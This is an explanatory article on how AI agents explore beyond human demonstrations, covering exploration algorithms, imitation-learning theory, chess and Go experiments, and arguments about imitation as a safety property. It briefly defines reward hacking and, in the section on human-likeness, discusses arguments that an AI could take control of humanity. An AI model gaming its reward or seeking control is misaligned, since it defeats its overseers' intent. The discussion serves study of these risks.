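# How AI agents explore actions humans have not taken, and how that exploration is limited

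## Imitation, exploration and the difference between them

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, and then faces the situation that results. The two broad ways to train an agent are imitation, in which it copies people who already do the task, and exploration, in which it tries actions with uncertain results to learn from what happens. An agent trained by imitation mostly does what people did, while one that explores can find options no person thought of but can also make mistakes no person would make. Many systems start from human examples and explore from there, so the practical questions are how much exploration adds to imitation, how much harder it makes the agent to predict, and whether limits on exploration work.

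### Definitions and a worked example

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *demonstration* is a record of the situations a person or other expert faced while doing a task and the action they took in each. An *imitation policy* is trained to predict and reproduce those actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network to make the expert's action more probable, without measuring whether that action was good.

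The imitator also gets no examples from situations the expert stayed out of. This problem arose with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s. Human drivers keep close to their path, so the recordings contained no examples of returning to it, and a small steering error could carry the van into a situation the network had never learned to handle. A later method called DAgger lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

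In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a score called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The reward might be for winning a game or writing code that passes a test. In tasks with many steps, the agent aims for the highest total reward, so an action that lowers the reward now can still be worth taking if it leads to more later. The designers choose the reward, but agents sometimes earn it in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that only repeats its best action so far is exploiting what it knows, and it learns nothing about the other actions.

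To illustrate the difference, suppose a person repeatedly chooses among the same four actions, each with a fixed reward.

| Action | Person | Imitation policy | Agent that acts at random 4% of the time | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −10 |

The person earns 0.59 per step on average, and the imitator earns 0.58. Nearly all of the difference comes from D, which the imitator takes about once in a thousand steps because neural networks of the usual kind give every action at least a little probability. The imitator's *support*, the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero, is wider than the person's.

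The person may not have taken action D because it is obviously terrible, and may not have taken action C because it never came to mind. Both actions are missing from the demonstrations, so an agent can't tell from them which reason applies to which action, and most of the difficulty with exploration starts with this ambiguity.

### Ways to explore

The crudest method is to act at random occasionally. An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks from all the actions at random, with equal chances. Suppose there are four actions, the agent has already measured A and B and rates A best, and epsilon is 4%. The agent then takes C and D about once each per 100 steps. Since the two are equally likely at every step, it tries D before C half the time.

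Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on what D does. Taking D instead of A loses 10.6, and taking C instead of A gains 0.3 on every later step, so about 36 steps of C make up for taking D once. If D is a recoverable mistake in a task that runs for thousands of steps, exploring is clearly worthwhile. But if D wrecks the machine or injures someone, there may be no later steps in which to make up the loss.

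Another defect of epsilon-greedy is that it never stops exploring at random. While the agent is still looking for C, it averages about 0.50 per step, worse than the person. Once C is its usual choice, it averages 0.78, well above the person, but it still takes D about once per 100 steps because the random draws ignore everything it has learned. An observer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement and miss the continued choices of D. Engineers often shrink epsilon over time to make these random draws rarer.

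Another kind of randomness is *sampling at a higher temperature*, common with language models, where the actions are words or pieces of words. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At T = 2, the imitator's probabilities become roughly 0.72 for A, 0.24 for B, and 0.024 each for C and D, which makes C and D each 24 times more likely than before. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order, so the agent still most often tries what the demonstrators did most often. The agent also learns nothing from a higher temperature alone, because some other process has to detect that C earned a high reward.

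More deliberate methods keep track of what the agent does not know. Under *optimism about uncertain actions*, the agent adds a bonus to its estimate for any action it has rarely tried. A common form of the rule picks the action with the largest value of

$$\hat r(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken it, $t$ is the number of steps so far, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. An action with no trials gets an unlimited bonus, so the agent tries all four actions almost at once. It is therefore certain to take D. But with $c$ at 1, a single trial of D pushes its estimate so low that the bonus would not bring the agent back within any realistic run. Epsilon-greedy may be lucky for a while and then takes D for ever; the optimistic rule takes it once.

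*Thompson sampling* gets a similar effect from probabilities. The agent holds a range of beliefs about each action's reward, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the action with the highest draw. How often it tries an action therefore roughly matches how likely it thinks that action is to be the best. If the agent knows the rewards of A and B, and thinks the rewards of C and D are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it will take A 36% of the time and C and D 32% each. Its belief about D is badly wrong because it rules out a reward below zero, and the agent can discover this only by taking D or hearing about D from someone else.

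The last common method, a *bonus for novelty*, changes the reward. The agent gets extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom visited, or situations where its predictions turn out wrong. This helps when the ordinary reward is rare. An agent that must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything will rarely succeed through random actions, but the bonus gives it rewards to follow in the meantime. The known failure is the "noisy TV" problem. A screen showing random images stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may keep watching it.

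These methods differ greatly in how quickly they find C and how often they return to D, but none lets the agent distinguish C from D before trying them. For that, the agent needs information from outside its own trials, for example from a person who knows about D, a simulator in which D does no damage, or a cautious assumption about anything unfamiliar.

### Three senses of "beyond imitation"

When people say that an agent has gone beyond its human teachers, they can mean quite different things. The most modest is that it *does the same actions more reliably*. The person chose A nine times in ten and B the rest of the time, and earned 0.59. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.6 without doing anything the person did not do. In harder tasks the gain can be large, because people get tired and make mistakes. This kind of improvement makes an agent easier to predict.

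An agent can also *combine known actions in a new way*. For example, a driver's recorded trips might run from a depot to a market and from the market to a station, but never from the depot to the station. An agent that joins the two trips makes one that nobody demonstrated, although every turn in it was recorded. The table above cannot show this case because it covers one choice at a time. Combinations also make the agent harder to supervise. A cleaner may use both bleach and ammonia every day without ever mixing them, and a supervisor who checks each action separately would see nothing unusual if an agent mixed them.

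Another sense is *taking an action no demonstrator took*, which in the example means C or D. These actions account for both the big gain, 0.9 against 0.6, and the loss of 10. Even this sense has an unclear boundary, because the imitation policy already gives C a probability of 0.001, and 1,000 actions drawn from it would include C at least once about 63% of the time. If reinforcement learning then makes C the agent's usual choice, one researcher may call that a discovery, since no person ever did it, and another may say that training only amplified something the imitator could already produce. Both describe the numbers correctly, but the first compares the agent with the demonstrators and the second compares it with the imitator.

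### Why some researchers want more exploration

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known recent case for exploration in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but probably not enough to exceed them across many important fields. One reason they give is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent. They say progress from such data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures. Their other reason applies however much data developers collect, because the record of human work does not contain theorems that nobody has proved.

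Silver and Sutton object to human judgement as a source of reward for similar reasons. In much language-model training, a person rates an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring program or measured tensile strength for a program that designs materials. Without this grounding, they write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and imitating that reasoning more accurately would not have corrected the mistake.

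Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that exploration can build on imitation, but it comes from a setting with no action D, because a failed proof wastes only computing time. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the earlier game-playing systems did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended reality.

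They acknowledge that exploration carries risks, because an agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits, while granting that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and its designers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward as its faults appear. Trials in the physical world also take time, which may slow progress. The argument about correction works for errors that people can see and undo, but it has little force for errors that would do unacceptable harm the first time they occurred.

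In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) predicted that AI will come to learn from experience instead of human data, and that this will make it much more powerful because it can keep acquiring new knowledge. In a later speech, covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works). Ordinary generative models do vary their output, he said, but they cannot tell which of the new things are good, so valuable ones can be lost.

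The imitator in the example takes C, the best action available, about once in a thousand steps. It receives no reward for this, so its probabilities don't change and it returns to A.

Sutton's criticism is narrower than the headline suggests, because he exempts systems that can evaluate their results, including the Go program AlphaGo, AlphaProof, and the programming agent Claude Code. As The Decoder notes, it remains open how far this process of trying actions and evaluating the results can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests. Sutton has a stake in the answer, since he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, as The Indian Express reported. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* features an interview in which the two founders maintain that the world is vastly more complex than any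 agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, no amount of exploring in a simulator before release could teach an agent everything it needs, and a month after release the agent may no longer have the policy that was tested.

### Human-likeness as a safety property

The narrowness of imitation appeals to people who worry about what a capable agent might do. Cohen and Hutter make the boldest version of this case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A program that took control and then accepted human extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which they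 argue is a safe target in this respect.

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator acquiring aims of its own. In one, which they attribute to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, very good prediction requires choices about what to pay attention to. Those choices serve a goal, accuracy, and an agent can best serve almost any goal by first taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in all the experience of the component making those choices, the choices have affected only the computation it is part of. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else fits that experience, and is much simpler than a model in which they also change events on Earth. By Occam's razor, the component would settle on the simpler model, which includes no way to take control of anything. The reply depends on this comparison of simplicity, which they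 argue for but do not measure. Their conclusion also covers only the risk of extinction. A faithful imitation of people would still commit fraud and cause accidents, as people do.

All of this assumes that the imitator imitates well. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks what imitating well would mean for a machine that cannot do what the person does. He is initially sympathetic to the "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", a guarantee that is easy to understand and would rule out most catastrophes. He also thinks the obvious objections can be answered. For instance, if people are too clumsy to demonstrate a task, the machine can imitate a person who has the help of another AI.

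He cannot resolve one difficulty, which he illustrates with a robot imitating a person who stacks blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over in a way that almost nobody could distinguish from the person's failure. By many natural standards of imitation, the robot's best policy is to fail every time, because that matches the person on 5% of trials, while a slow success never matches anything the person did. The KL divergence, the usual mathematical measure of the gap between two policies, also favors constant failure. Measured from the robot to the person, it is finite (ln 20, or about 3) for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person gives that action a probability of zero. Some methods for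 limiting exploration penalize the agent by this same quantity, called a KL penalty.

The person wants the slow, successful stack, an action no demonstrator took. So the guarantee fails, both because the robot cannot keep to what the person would do and because nobody would want it to. The robot's actual behaviour depends on how its training approximates an aim it cannot reach. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano falls back on maximisation, in which the system pursues either good outcomes or a high score from a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This is sensible, but it brings back the reward and the problems that made imitation attractive. Christiano acknowledges this, and still thinks it worth some time to try to repair direct imitation.

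He disagrees with Cohen and Hutter largely over their premise that a highly advanced imitator can be expected to imitate people well. He expects most realistic systems to fall short of an exact match in any complex domain, even if they beat people at many other things. How close the match is may vary by task, since a program that writes text produces the same kind of output as the people it imitates, while a robot arm does not move like a human hand. Even in the four-action example the match is slightly off, because the imitator takes D about once in a thousand steps and the person never takes it.

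## Theory of discovery: what imitation can reach and what finding more costs

### How copying errors add up

The trouble ALVINN had on the road has a mathematical form. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and an imitator departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. If its mistakes stayed separate, it would make about Tε of them. But a mistake at step t that takes it outside the demonstrations can spoil all the T − t steps that follow, and adding this up over the whole task gives a total that grows with T². Ross and Bagnell proved the bound in 2010:

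$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the imitator and $\pi^\star$ the expert.

In some tasks, an imitator's mistakes can grow roughly with the square of the sequence length, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In one example they cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own output, so a mistake feeds into the next prediction. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 items, the program would average 0.1 mistakes per sequence if mistakes didn't affect later predictions. The formula for this example gives about 4.7, and the worst-case bound is 10.

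Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to get rid of the square. It works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recording.
2. The new policy does the task, and the learner records every situation it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a fresh policy on the whole collection.
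5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the learner keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, because early policies make mistakes that lead to situations later policies never reach. In practice, the simplest version, where the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

The guarantee for DAgger is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

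Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing the total cost when the expert takes over after some number of steps with the total cost when it takes over one step later. The later handover adds at most $u$, and only if the learner's extra action was wrong. Adding up $T$ of these comparisons gives $uT\epsilon$.

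The guarantee therefore depends on $u$. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, a competent driver corrects it within a second, and $u$ is small. If the car has gone off a cliff, the expert cannot recover, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the error can again grow with $T^2$. DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to act and make mistakes, and an expert to label them. This is a mild kind of exploration, and its safety depends on how recoverable the mistakes are.

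For years the T² bound was the standard argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to how theorists had measured the imitator's error. The older analysis counts the share of steps on which the policy's choice differs from the expert's. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1/p) over the expert's actions, where p is the probability the policy gave each action. Practitioners already train imitators with this loss, and language models are trained with it to predict text. Minimising it fits the probability of whole demonstrations, not just of the average step.

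The key step in their proof is simple. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert pass through the same situations, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof can therefore measure that chance on the expert's runs and apply it to the learner's, with no penalty for the switch. With $J$ now standing for total reward, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

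$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task has disappeared. If a task pays a single reward of 1 at the end, $R$ is 1 however long it runs. If every step can pay 1, $R$ equals T and the loss grows linearly, which is the growth DAgger achieves on tasks with recoverable mistakes.

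The older bound still holds. But when one rule governs every step, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that rule, and in the tasks where errors compound worst, the per-step error falls as the demonstrations get longer. Foster and colleagues also show that no imitation method, interactive or not, can beat linear growth in general, even in a task with only two situations and two actions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the expert was a program, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

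Growth with T² remains in two cases. The first is when the policy has a separate rule for each step, so learning step 3 doesn't help with step 4. DAgger can still help there. The second is when the expert varies its actions and every step carries reward. In the worst case, even an interactive method then needs a number of demonstrations that grows with T². This is a problem for imitating humans, because people do vary their actions, like the person in the four-action example who sometimes chose B. The problem is smaller when the variations make little difference to the reward.

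Foster, Block and Misra assume that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's own. Christiano's block-stacking robot breaks this assumption because it cannot stack as fast as the person. But this line of work does not have to assume that the expert is good. Its bounds limit how much worse than the expert the learner can do, and do not cover how the learner might do better.

### How an imitator can beat its teachers

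The best evidence that a model can outperform the people it imitates comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of human games, drawn from a database of about a billion. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. It learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or a reward for winning. The researchers then rated the models by playing them against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. At a temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, but the model capped at 1,500 did not pass its cap.

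An imitator that samples at the ordinary temperature cannot outperform its best teacher, as Zhang and colleagues prove for an idealised case with unlimited data. When several teachers each supply an equal share of the examples, the imitator learns the average of their action probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best teacher's.

Lowering the temperature can make an imitator play sound moves more often than the players it copies. Suppose five players often face the same position. Each plays the same sound move 39% of the time, a favourite blunder 60% of the time and a brilliant move 1% of the time, and no two share a blunder. An imitator of all five plays the sound move 39% of the time, each blunder 12% and the brilliant move 1%. At a temperature of 0.5 the sound move rises to about 68%, and near zero the imitator plays nothing else.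 Although each player usually blunders, the sound move is the imitator's most likely move because all five players share it, while their blunders are split among five different moves.

The brilliant move, by contrast, becomes rarer. It falls from 1 time in 100 to about 1 in 2,200 at a temperature of 0.5, and towards never as the temperature drops further. The vote favors the moves the teachers play most between them, whether or not those moves win games. If all five had shared the same blunder, a low temperature would have made that blunder the imitator's only move. So voting can make a good move more likely when many teachers play it some of the time, but it makes a good move that hardly any of them plays less likely than it was in the raw imitation.

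The chess results fit this account. For the model capped at 1,000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1,500 failed because its teachers varied too little. A player rated 1,000 may play roughly like one rated 1,500 with random errors added, but the same relationship doesn't hold between 1,500 and 2,000. They found less varied moves under the higher caps, though they had only three caps and could compare only positions that were common enough. They also state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

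In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers looked for other ways a model could outperform its teachers. They built an artificial world of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Voting again let the model outperform its teachers. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

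Another way is for each expert to write mostly about what they know. The model then learns each subject mainly from people who are right about it, much as a reader of legal forums mostly hears from lawyers. With enough experts, the model could be nearly perfect even if each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. This also works when the non-experts share a misconception and would outvote the experts.

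The hardest test used questions no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a person was born, when one expert knows the country and another knows its capital. A larger model got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for a baseline that exploits simple shortcuts in the data. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate fact first. Abreu and colleagues note that this step turns the problem back into the easier one of picking the right expert for each part.

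This is progress beyond any single teacher, like joining the two recorded trips in the driving example, but each component fact was already in the training data. The researchers say their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

### The price of finding something new

Suppose a lock opens only after ten correct actions in a row, and an agent that imitates humans takes each correct action with a probability of 10%. If the agent learns only at the end whether the lock opened, a run succeeds with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion runs on average. If the lock instead clicks after each correct action, the agent can learn the steps one at a time. Each step takes ten tries on average, so opening the lock takes about 100 tries.

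| Probability of the correct action at each step | Average tries with a signal only at the end | Average tries with a signal after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 billion | 100 |
| 1% | 100 billion billion | 1,000 |

Both the starting policy and the signal greatly affect how long the lock takes to open. Without clicks, an imitator that gives each correct action a 50% probability can open it in an afternoon, but at 1% no computer will ever open it. With clicks, even the worst imitator in the table needs only 1,000 tries.

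Failed tries also have consequences. Opening the lock in 100 tries still means about 90 wrong actions. If each try had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing something irreversible, 100 tries would cause it about 10% of the time, and ten billion almost certainly would. Theorists have proved more general results about the danger of thorough exploration.

### Coverage and the base model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually begins with a base model that has already learned to predict text. How much probability this starting policy gives to good answers is its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what coverage makes possible. They use the coefficient

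$$C = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a complete response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^\star$ is the policy that training aims for. It is the largest factor by which training must multiply the probability of any response, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. For the ten-step lock, with a target policy that always opens it, C is ten billion. Roughly speaking, C is the number of responses a developer has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by luck. Experimenters on language models measure something similar with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

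The target policy in their theory isn't simply the one with the highest reward. It maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the base model},$$

so β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This limits what training can find, because the penalty keeps C from exceeding $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Take the lock again, with a reward of 1 for opening it and β at 0.1. Always opening it would cost a KL divergence of about 23, for a penalty of 2.3, which is more than the reward is worth. The best policy under this penalty opens the lock only about twice in a million runs. To make it open the lock half the time, the designers would have to lower β to about 0.043. A penalty that holds an agent close to its base model can thus rule out a discovery even when the search for it costs nothing.

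Foster and colleagues separately count the responses that someone must score and the responses that the computer must draw from the model. Earlier theorists had shown that the first number can be kept low without good coverage. XPO, a method that adds a bonus for exploration, needs only a moderate number of scores even when the base model almost never gives a good response. But nobody knows how to carry out its calculation efficiently.

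Their first theorem shows that poor coverage makes more computation necessary. Unless an algorithm has at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, there are problems on which it must draw about C samples, or a number exponential in 1/β if that is smaller. The bound also has a third term, which hardly matters when the model has many adjustable parameters. The proof uses a problem with a single good response among a vast number of others. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that response appears, which takes about C samples. It can also search for model settings that make the response likely, but the number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

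They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and an amount of computation in line with that limit. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and gets scores only for pairs that differ in a way the scored pairs do not yet cover. Extra draws take computing time but do not add to the scoring. It then fits a model of the reward, ignores that model's predictions wherever the scored pairs provide too little information, and draws from the base model again, keeping responses with high predicted reward more often than others. It gets scores for these responses, refits the reward model and repeats.

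This separation also helps an agent that acts in the world, because it need not carry out responses that are drawn but never scored. But the finished policy also works by drawing responses and discarding them, so a single answer can take around C draws. With C at ten billion, opening the lock would still be infeasible.

Another of their theorems concerns algorithms that explore only by adjusting the model during training, so that the result is an ordinary policy that answers in one draw. In their setting, no such algorithm can both use few scores and run in a reasonable time, even if the time allowed grows with C. Extra computation when choosing what to try therefore achieves something that changing the training objective provably can't.

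The last result is the formal counterpart of the clicks. If the target policy can be written as one that chooses each word or word piece in turn, an algorithm can explore step by step, and its running time depends on coverage at each step instead of coverage of whole responses. For the lock, the relevant number drops from ten billion to ten. Nobody has to supply the clicks, because the algorithm learns to estimate how promising each partial response is. It must be able to return to a partial response and try a different continuation, which is easy with text but usually impossible for a surgeon or a delivery robot.

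These results hold for a simple family of policies, roughly language models in which training adjusts only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that full models train similarly, but they present their work as a starting point. The lower bound is also a worst case. Real problems may contain hints that the hidden response lacks, such as a nearly correct proof that resembles a correct one.

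### Imitation with exploration added

Demonstrations can supply some of the feedback that is missing when rewards are rare. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, studied navigation tasks in which an ordinary reinforcement learner always fails because the only reward comes for reaching the goal. Their agent could see where an expert went but not which actions it took. A second network learned to tell the agent's paths from the expert's, and the agent earned an extra reward when its path looked like the expert's, so it had feedback to learn from long before it first reached the goal.

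The same reward becomes a hindrance once the agent can do things the expert can't. Suppose the expert can move only up, down, left and right on a grid, while the agent can also move diagonally. Diagonal moves are faster, but they distinguish the agent from the expert, so the imitation reward penalizes them. Żołna and colleagues therefore switch that reward off at random, and more often as the agent's success rate rises. If the agent reaches the goal 80% of the time, it trains without the imitation reward in about 80% of runs. They report that these agents used the extra actions more and were not limited to the expert's performance. The reward for reaching the goal was the true task reward, so the agent could learn whether leaving the expert's path had helped.

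A bolder approach trains the agent without the true reward. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILDE, which encourages exploration by adding two novelty bonuses to an imitation reward. The first, a curiosity bonus, is given when a model trained on the demonstrations predicts wrongly, so it tends to be highest where the demonstrator never went. The second rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has recently visited. The game's actual score is used only to grade the result.

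In tests on six Atari games, ILDE was given only a tenth of the play leading up to the demonstrator's first lost life. The demonstrator was a program trained on the real score. ILDE beat it in all six games and averaged 5.33 times its score, while an agent with only the imitation reward averaged 0.37 times. ILDE still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score without the imitation reward, but only 0.64 times without the curiosity reward. The demonstrations seem to have helped mostly by showing the agent what was already familiar, so that it could explore elsewhere. Results also varied widely between training runs. In StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 with a standard deviation of 38,557, against the demonstrator's 22,495.

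Zhao and colleagues designed ILDE on the assumption that seeking novelty also earns reward in the task, and they credit part of its gain to that match rather than to any understanding of what the demonstrator was trying to do. The assumption holds in many Atari games, where a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new things. ILDE's advantage was smaller on simulated robot tasks. On a two-legged walker, it scored 998, compared with 997 for an earlier method driven by curiosity alone.

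The ILDE paper also proves that a theoretical version of its method approaches the best possible policy as training continues. "Best" here means the best mixture of resembling the expert and finding novelty, so in a task where unfamiliar situations are mostly dangerous, an agent could do very well by that standard and very badly at the task. The paper also says that the proof does not carry over directly to the program it tested.

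## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Go allows an unusually direct comparison of imitation and exploration, because the same kind of network can learn from human games or from its own play, and the two versions can then play each other to determine which is stronger. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Records of skilled play go back more than four centuries, so there are many human games to learn from. No program can try every position, because the board has about 10^170 possible configurations.

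### AlphaGo and move 37

According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the company's program learned in two stages. A policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The program then played against different versions of itself and improved by reinforcement learning. A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used the policy network to narrow its search to plausible moves, followed those moves and the likely replies, and used the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

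In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its best-known move was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version, thought no experienced player would ever have chosen it, in remarks published by Google Arts & Culture. A program that only imitated people would have played it about once in 10,000 such positions and gained nothing from it. AlphaGo's search looked at where the move led and rated the result above those of the moves people would have made.

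*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and people lack. The move's low probability alone can't establish that, because DeepMind gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance for the 78th move Lee Sedol played two games later, which helped him win. A very strong player may still find a move that people rarely play.

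### Go without human games

AlphaGo's training still began with human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from a random network and learned only by self-play. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a position the search has not yet evaluated.
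2. The program records how often the simulations chose each move, and who won the game.
3. The network trains to predict both.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the previous best and replaces it if it wins by a margin of more than 55%.

The training loss is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual winner, $v$ the network's prediction of the winner, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's probabilities for the moves, $\mathbf{p}$ the network's own, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is the logarithmic loss that trains ordinary imitators, with the search in the place of the human expert. AlphaGo Zero is therefore still an imitator of a kind, but its teacher is its own search, which usually finds stronger moves than the network does unaided. When the network catches up a little, the search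 built on it gets stronger as well.

New moves come in through the search. At each point, a simulation follows the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average evaluation so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have followed it, and this $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The formula again applies optimism about uncertain actions, but the bonus also depends on $P$.

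That dependence would keep the search from trying a move like the 37th. Suppose a familiar move has an evaluation of 0.2, while an untried one starts at zero and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With $c$ at 1, the untried move would get its first simulation after about four million others, and AlphaGo Zero runs only 1,600. Silver and colleagues therefore mix random noise into the probabilities for the current position, with a weight of one quarter. If the unlikely move happens to get a fifth of the noise, its probability rises to about 5%, and the search tries it within a few dozen simulations. The search soon stops simulating the move if it is bad, but if it is good, the search simulates it more, the program starts to play it, and the network learns to propose it without the noise.

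After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of identical design to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online server. They then compared the two networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network. But the player that used the self-play network was much stronger, and it had overtaken the human-trained player within a day. Better prediction of people did not produce better play. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won professional games, but its table of errors has the self-play network ahead, at 0.177 against 0.207.)

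Training on human games is clearly unnecessary for superhuman Go, but it is less clear whether it does any harm. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm, but it was first trained on human games and also used board features that people had designed by hand, so its loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

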